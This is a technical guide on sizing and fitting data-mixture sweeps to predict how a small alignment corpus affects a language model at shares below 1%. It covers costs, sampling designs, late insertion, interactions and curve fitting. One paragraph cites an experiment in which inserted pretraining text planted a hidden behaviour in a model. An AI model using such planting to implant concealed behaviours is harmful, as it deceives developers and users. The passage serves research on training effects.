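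The design needs 1 billion unique tokens to avoid repetition at every share. With a corpus of 100 million tokens, the model would see each document three times at 3% and ten times at 10%, so the upper end of the curve would reflect both share and repetition. A developer with the smaller corpus could stop at 1% and use the two spare runs at 0.03%. If the target run will repeat its documents, the proxy runs should match the number of repetitions as closely as possible.

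Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. That is 2.4 × 10¹⁹ for each run of the smaller model, 9.6 × 10¹⁹ for each run of the larger one, and 1.3 × 10²¹ for the whole sweep. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 GPU-hours for a full run, which works out to about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour by the same formula. At that speed, the smaller runs take about 21 GPU-hours each and the larger ones 84. The whole sweep takes about 1,140 GPU-hours and costs roughly $2,000 at the hourly price implied by their costs. Small models often use GPUs less efficiently, so the real cost could be twice as high.

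The sweep would cost about 6% as much as one of the alignment pretraining runs. But models this small are unlikely to give useful answers to questions about AI behaviour, and in the charter experiments, the documents didn't affect even a model with 4 billion parameters. Thirty runs at the scale Tice and colleagues used would take 600,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million. To study behaviour, most developers will need to test fewer shares or use a cheaper design that adds the source late in training.

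### Other ways to choose the mixtures

Ye and colleagues choose shares by repeated halving, which also spaces them logarithmically. Going from 10% to 0.01% takes about ten halvings, against six steps in the design above, so halving gives a more detailed curve but allows fewer repeats for the same budget. They vary all the sources at once, which suits the search for a whole mixture but makes it harder to isolate the effect of one small source. They describe their sampling rule as intuitive and call for designs with better theoretical support.

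Developers who are already running a random sweep over all sources could sample low shares more often by setting the small source to zero in a quarter of the runs and drawing its share log-uniformly between 0.01% and 10% in the rest. In a sweep of 40 runs, about 20 would then have positive shares below 1%, including about 10 below 0.1%, far more than with uniform sampling. This design can also show whether the small source's effect depends on the rest of the mixture. However, because the other sources vary too, estimating that effect requires a formula that accounts for them correctly.

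Many sweeps draw their mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each source. Lowering the small source's parameter is easy but crude. With a parameter of 0.1 for the small source and 1 for each of six others, the small source's share is below 0.1% in about 62% of runs. But it is below 0.001% in 39% of all runs, and these mostly serve as extra runs without the source.

Statisticians have studied mixture experiments for decades, in fields such as food and chemicals. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) applies their methods to the RegMix sweep of 512 runs over 17 sources. It looks for the set of mixtures that minimises the average variance of a formula's predictions over the whole simplex. In simulations, a formula fitted to about 350 mixtures chosen this way ranked new mixtures as accurately as one fitted to the original 512 random mixtures.

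The same design would be a poor choice for a rare source, because most of its shares are 0, 50% or 100%. Those shares are the most informative if the true curve is linear or quadratic, as Mao and Du assumed, but they warn that such a formula may be too restrictive if the real response has thresholds or strong local irregularities. Limiting the design to small shares doesn't fully solve the problem. If we assume the response is a straight line between 0 and 1%, we get the most precise estimate of its slope by putting half the runs at each end, but then we can't detect whether the response is actually curved.

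In a sequential design, researchers choose each run after seeing the results of earlier ones. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a formula from many starting points and keep several sets of constants that fit the data about equally well. They then choose the run that should most reduce the uncertainty in the predictions they care about, relative to its cost.

On a data-mixing task with 504 available runs, the method achieved an average R² of 0.64 on the mixtures to be predicted when it used a fifth of the runs. A standard method that keeps only the best fit achieved 0.57, and random choice achieved −0.36, which is worse than guessing the average. With half the runs, both this method and the standard one reached 0.95, and random choice reached 0.70. Results varied widely between attempts, so the advantage over the standard method is uncertain, but the advantage over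 random choice is large.

A developer can do something similar by hand. After the first 20 or so runs, they can fit an exponential, a shifted power and a curve with a threshold, then place the next runs where the predictions differ most. In the earlier constructed example, the exponential and the plain power law fitted the same data almost perfectly but differed by about 0.65 at a share of 0.1%. A single run there would have ruled out the exponential. Li and colleagues caution that their method may be unreliable if the response changes abruptly in a region that neither the first runs nor the formula covers, so the first batch should span the full range of shares.

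### Adding the source late in training

All the runs can share most of their training. The developer trains one model without the small source, saves a checkpoint, and continues from it several times, each with a different proportion of that source. If the branches start after 90% of training, the shared part and 30 branches together take about as much compute as 3.9 full runs.

Developers already judge small sources by adding them to the data for a short continuation of a partly trained model. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers trained a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model for another 40 billion tokens, with 30% of the data from the source under test. They considered this more efficient than running scaling-law experiments for every small dataset. The Allen Institute for AI's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes 19 short runs of this kind, which used 130 billion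 tokens in total. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) uses runs of six lengths, from 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens, to see how a source's value changes with the amount of training. All three studies gave the new source at least 10% of the mixture, so their results don't directly show what happens below 1%.

Branches also seem to be less noisy than full runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) continued a 1.6-billion-parameter model from its 90% checkpoint on three separate sets of data. The average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, though scores on one benchmark differed by up to 1.7 points. Part of this stability comes from the shared checkpoint, so the spread between branches understates how much the result would vary if the developer trained a new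 model from scratch. Branching from two independently trained checkpoints gives some indication of that variation.

The main drawback of late insertion is that it doesn't measure the effect of spreading the corpus throughout pretraining. A corpus that makes up 1% of the last tenth of training is 0.1% of all the tokens, but the model sees it later and has less time to forget it than if it were spread throughout. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that seeing documents last may amplify their effect, but that mixing them throughout pretraining might work better. Any advantage of late insertion may also disappear after post-training, as it did in the alignment pretraining experiments. The design is a good choice if the developer plans to add the corpus late. If the corpus will be spread throughout pretraining, branches can help reject weak documents, but the curve has to come from full runs.

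### Several small sources at once

Tuning two small sources separately and combining the results avoids testing every combination of their shares, which would take 64 mixtures with eight shares each. Sedova and colleagues tested this approach for Wikipedia and scientific papers with a 101-million-parameter model. A law fitted to two-source mixtures recommended 35 repetitions of Wikipedia and 17 of the papers. When they used both recommendations in a single mixture with web text, the average loss on the two sources was lower than in any mixture they had tried that divided the tokens in proportion to the sizes of the sources.

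The combined model was still worse than two separate models, each trained on web text and one of the sources. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the combined model had to learn both sources from the same number of tokens. The test also didn't include a full search over separate shares for the two sources, so it doesn't show how close the combination came to the best one. The exact number of repetitions may not matter much, since Sedova and colleagues found that a wide range gave nearly the same loss.

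Competition for space is a minor concern when the sources are very small, since ten corpora at 0.1% each take only 1% of the tokens. Ordinary interactions may also be negligible. In Mao and Du's quadratic formula, the interaction between two sources is a coefficient times the product of their shares. Their largest coefficient, for web text and arXiv papers, was −2.62. For two sources at 0.1% each, a coefficient of that size would change the loss by less than 0.000003.

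That reassurance depends on the quadratic formula, which can't represent a steep early drop in loss. Suppose two alignment corpora train the same behavior, and the reducible loss is (1 + 1500h)^−0.4, where h is their combined share. Each corpus alone reduces the loss by 0.307 at a share of 0.1%. The sum of the two effects is 0.614, but including both at 0.1% reduces the loss by only 0.426, because the model has already learned from the first corpus most of what it would learn from the second.

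Separate tuning can also fail in the other direction, when a lesson has a threshold that two corpora reach together but neither reaches alone. Corpora can also conflict, for example if one shows an AI always deferring to its developers and the other shows it refusing harmful instructions. In all these cases, the developer should test the corpora together.

The basic test for an interaction between two corpora uses four mixtures: neither corpus, the first alone, the second alone and both. The interaction is L₁₂ − L₁ − L₂ + L₀, where the subscripts show which corpora are present. Because this combines four noisy results instead of two, detecting an interaction of 0.02 takes eight runs of each mixture, twice as many as detecting a difference of that size between two mixtures. A developer who can't do all 32 runs can at least train the planned combination a few times and check that it does roughly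 as well as you would expect from the results for each corpus alone.

Inserting many unrelated sources into one run takes less compute than training a separate model for each. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes pretraining experiments that share a single model like this. To check for interference, the researchers changed the amount of one inserted source over 100 training steps and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. When they increased the amount of text that planted a hidden behaviour, only that behaviour changed significantly. Sharing a run works best when each source affects a different outcome. If several alignment corpora were meant to improve the same behaviour, they would all affect the same measurements, and researchers couldn't tell from a single run which corpus was responsible.

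## Fitting the low-share curve and testing the prediction

Once a sweep has runs at zero and at several shares below 1%, fitting a curve to them takes minutes, but deciding whether to trust the curve takes longer. A simulated sweep is a useful example of both steps because we know its true curve.

The simulation uses 20 of the smaller model's runs from the 30-run budget and leaves out the two that replaced only text about AI. The true drop in loss at share h is 0.4·[1 − (1 + h/0.1%)^−0.5], which is 0.117 at the planned share of 0.1%. Each run has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

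| Share | Runs | Mean drop in loss from the zero-share runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.012 |
| 0.03% | 2 | 0.054 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.113 |
| 0.3% | 2 | 0.189 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.282 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.324 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.366 |

### Fit the drop, not the loss

A fit can have a low error on the raw loss and still be badly wrong about the effect of a small source, so it is better to fit the drop in loss relative to the zero-share runs. The baseline loss also differs between model sizes. When Bethune and colleagues omitted each model's loss before fine-tuning from their forgetting law, the average error rose from 0.49% to 1.05%.

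The zero-share mean has an error of about 0.004 for six runs. Forcing the curve through it would turn a chance error in the baseline into an apparent effect at every other share. It is safer to add a constant b to the curve and treat the zero-share mean as one more measurement.

Each mean should count in proportion to its precision. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, a mean of n runs gets the weight n/σ². In this sweep, an estimate of σ pooled from all the repeated runs would be accurate to about 20%. The fit then minimises

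χ² = Σ n_i·(d_i − f(h_i))²/σ²,

where d_i is the measured drop at share h_i and f(h_i) the fitted one. For a correct curve, χ² should be close to the number of shares minus the number of fitted constants.

The finite number of test prompts adds a second source of noise to measured rates of behaviour. With m independent prompts and a true rate p, the variance of one run's measured rate is τ² + p(1 − p)/m, where τ is the standard deviation of the real variation between runs. If τ is 3 percentage points and p is 30%, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 3.6 points with 500 prompts and 3.1 with 4,000. A standard deviation calculated from the measured rates of repeated runs already includes the noise from the prompts, so the developer shouldn't add it again.

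### Compare several curves

The main candidate is

L(h) = c + k·(1 + h/h₀)^−a,

where h₀ is the share around which the curve bends. It corresponds to 1/B in the forgetting law. The drop from zero is k·[1 − (1 + h/h₀)^−a], so c cancels out.

A straight line and an exponential are useful alternatives to compare. A threshold curve can use the same shifted power but start at a positive share. Another alternative is the additive law with the other sources' contribution held fixed, which gives a drop of k·x/(1 + x), where x = (h/s)^γ and s is the share that produces half the total drop.

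The fitting routine should start from many sets of constants. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the choice of optimiser, error measure and starting values can each change the fitted law considerably. Bethune and colleagues used a grid of 2,250 starting points, with values of B from 1 to about 160,000, which put the bend in the curve at shares from 100% down to 0.0006%.

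The table shows the fits to the simulated sweep. The constants include b, and the threshold is fixed at 0.005%.

| Curve | Fitted constants | χ² | Predicted drop at 0.1% | Predicted drop at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 1,510 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| Exponential | 3 | 61 | 0.084 | 0.001 |
| Shifted power | 4 | 3 | 0.113 | 0.002 |
| Additive law | 4 | 4 | 0.113 | 0.004 |
| Shifted power starting at 0.005% | 4 | 4 | 0.112 | 0 |

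With eight means and four constants, χ² should be around 4, and a value above 9.5 would justify rejecting the curve at the 5% level. The line and the exponential fail badly. The other three fit well and agree at 0.1%, even though the slope at zero is infinite for the additive law and flat for the threshold curve.

For the shifted power, the usual linear approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.101 to 0.125 at a 0.1% share. Comparing the four runs at that share directly with the six at zero gives 0.100 to 0.126, so the curve adds almost no precision at a share the sweep has already tested. It is more useful for predicting shares between the tested ones.

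### When the data cannot determine h₀

If all the positive shares are far below h₀, the curve is nearly a straight line with slope k·a/h₀, so doubling both k and h₀ barely changes it. At a share of h₀/20, with a = 0.5, the curve differs from the line by about 4% of the effect. The developer can still predict the effect of other shares in that range but can't tell where the benefit will level off.

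If all the positive shares are far above h₀, the 1 in the formula hardly matters. At 100 times h₀, with a = 0.4, leaving it out changes the power term by 0.4%. The curve is roughly c + k·h₀^a·h^−a, so the data determine the product k·h₀^a but not k and h₀ separately. Adding runs at zero gives a value for c + k, which in principle determines h₀. But that estimate of h₀ depends on the formula being right between zero and the smallest positive share, where there are no data.

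A profile of χ² against h₀ shows the problem. To compute it, the developer fixes h₀ at a series of values, refits the other constants each time and records χ². The values of h₀ whose χ² is within 3.84 of the minimum form an approximate 95% interval. The next table shows the profile for all 20 runs and for only the ten runs with a share of zero or at least 1%.

| h₀ | χ², all 20 runs | χ², ten runs | Drop at 0.1% predicted from the ten runs |
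|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 45 | 0.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.05% | 7.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.2% | 8.4 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 27 | 2.4 | 0.08 |

With all the runs, χ² has a clear minimum near the true h₀ of 0.1%, and the interval is roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. With the ten runs, every value in the table is acceptable, and the best fit is h₀ = 0.01%, a tenth of the true value. Someone who looked only at that best fit would see nearly perfect agreement and predict a drop of 0.17, almost 50% too large.

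### Test the prediction in order

The first test leaves out the lowest positive share, refits the curve and predicts the missing result. Fitted without the two runs at 0.01%, the shifted power curve predicts a drop of about 0.019 at that share, while the measured drop is 0.012.

The developer should then compare this error with the measured drop in loss. An error of 0.007 is only 0.3% of a loss of 2.5, but more than half of the drop. Noise alone would typically cause an error of about 0.008, so this error is no reason to reject the curve, but the test is too weak to rule out a threshold just below 0.01%. Leaving out the four runs at 0.1% is a more informative test, and the curve fitted to the other 16 predicts the mean of those four to within about 0.002.

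An average error over all held-out runs can't replace these tests, because it can hide larger errors on some of the runs. In *Skaling* (2026), which compares scaling laws for model size and training length, the standard additive law had an error of about 2.3% overall but 3.47% for runs close to the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

Next, the developer should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs with replacement within each share, refitting the curve, and repeating this several hundred times. A share with only one run would give the same value every time, so for sparse sweeps it is better to add fresh noise of the measured size to the fitted curve's values and refit the curve to those.

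Resampling checkpoints instead of runs gives intervals that are too narrow. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* fit 1,062 measurements, about eight from each run. If all the measurements from a run share the same random error, treating them as independent makes the interval almost three times too narrow.

The fourth step is to report the range of predictions from every formula that fits acceptably. At a share of 0.1%, the predictions of the three acceptable formulas differ by about 0.001, much less than the uncertainty from noise. At 0.001%, they range from no effect to 0.004. More repeats at the existing shares wouldn't resolve this difference, because it comes from the lack of runs below 0.01%.

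Finally, the developer should train a pair of larger models, one without the source and one at the planned share. If a pair with 1.6 billion parameters gave a drop of 0.098, this would agree with the predicted 0.113, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.014. The effect would not have disappeared at the larger size, but the test could easily miss a change of 0.02. The three runs at each share in the 30-run budget would reduce the standard deviation to 0.008.

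In this sweep, a 0.1% share lowers the loss on the corpus by 0.10 to 0.13 in 10-billion-token runs of the smaller model, and by a broadly similar amount in the larger one. The sweep doesn't support predictions for shares below 0.01% or for much longer runs.

### How errors build up in chained laws

Predicting the loss of a much larger target run usually takes several laws in sequence. Ye and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on 30 billion tokens of each mixture. For each run, they fitted a law for training steps and extrapolated it to 100 billion tokens. They then fitted a law for model size to those predictions and extrapolated it to 1 billion parameters. Finally, they fitted the data mixing law to the resulting forecasts rather than to measured losses.

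Their final predictions were below the observed losses, and they warned that nesting laws can introduce an error at every stage. An error shared by two mixtures cancels when the developer compares them. But if the predicted loss is 0.030 too low with the alignment corpus and 0.025 too low without it, the comparison makes the corpus look 0.005 better than it is.

Extrapolation also magnifies random noise. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of model size, we can forecast the loss at 1.6 billion parameters by doubling the loss at 400 million and subtracting the loss at 100 million. If the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.01, the forecast has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.01, or 0.022. The difference between two such forecasts, one with the source and one without, has a standard deviation of 0.032. At 6.4 billion parameters, the standard deviation of this difference is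 0.051, several times larger than many plausible effects of a small source.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show the same problem with real models in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted a scaling law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Poorly tuned training settings add more error. Sixteen configurations per size were too few to estimate the law reliably, and an accurate estimate needed 256.

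Predicting behaviour or benchmark scores from the predicted loss adds another step, which can make the forecast much less accurate. *Signal and Noise* converts the loss on a task into a score with an S-shaped curve, U(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b. The curve's steepest slope has size a·|k|/4. If a is 0.6 and |k| is 20, an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted score by up to 6 percentage points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a forecast that failed in this way because the target model was close to the steepest part of the curve.

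*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) compared chained laws with a formula that predicts accuracy directly from training compute. On larger held-out models, the chained laws had an average relative error of 6.4% to 6.7%, while the direct formula had 2.0%. On one benchmark, a chained law fitted the smaller models better than a different direct formula did but extrapolated worse.

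Predicting behaviour from loss has a more basic problem for alignment text. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data, and they warn that changing the data breaks this relationship. Adding an alignment corpus changes the data, which is another reason to fit behaviour directly against share. If a chain of laws is unavoidable, each resampled set of runs should go through every law, so that the final interval includes the random errors from all the stages.

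### Signs of a failed fit

Several warning signs are visible before any larger run:

- The errors at low shares all have the same sign. In the simulated sweep, the straight line overestimates the drop at zero, 0.01% and 0.03%. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that systematic errors of this kind can come from a missed change of regime or an effect of the data mixture.
- An exponent is stuck at its bound. With h₀ fixed at 0.01%, the fit to all 20 runs pushes a down to zero, because the shifted power can't bend in the way the data require. If a and h₀ both keep growing instead, the curve is turning into an exponential, and the separate values mean nothing.
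- Formulas that fit equally well disagree by more than the predicted effect, as they do here at 0.001%.
- The best share moves as training gets longer. The additive law can't represent this, because its best mixture is the same for every model size and number of tokens.

The last sign is common when a source is scarce. The best choice of documents can also change as training gets longer. When Sedova and colleagues compared quality filters, the top 5% of documents gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which a larger set did better. The researchers also tested shares chosen with a formula that ignored repetition. The median run wasted 88% of its training tokens, meaning that the best shares would have reached the same loss with only 12% as many. When they chose shares with their own law, the figure was still 26%.

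### What to report

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details that others would need to reproduce the fit. A prediction for a small source should come with at least the following:

- every share in the sweep, including zero, with the number of runs at each and what the source displaced;
- the number of unique tokens in the source and how often each run repeated them, for both the proxy runs and the target run;
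- the model sizes, run lengths and seeds, and whether runs at different shares used the same seeds and documents;
- the outcome measured, the standard deviation between runs and, for behaviour, the number of test prompts;
- every formula tried, including those that failed, with the weights, starting values and any constants that reached a bound;
- the predicted difference from zero share, with an interval that covers both the noise between runs and the disagreement among acceptable formulas;
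- the error on the lowest held-out share, as a fraction of the effect there, and the result of the larger pair of runs.
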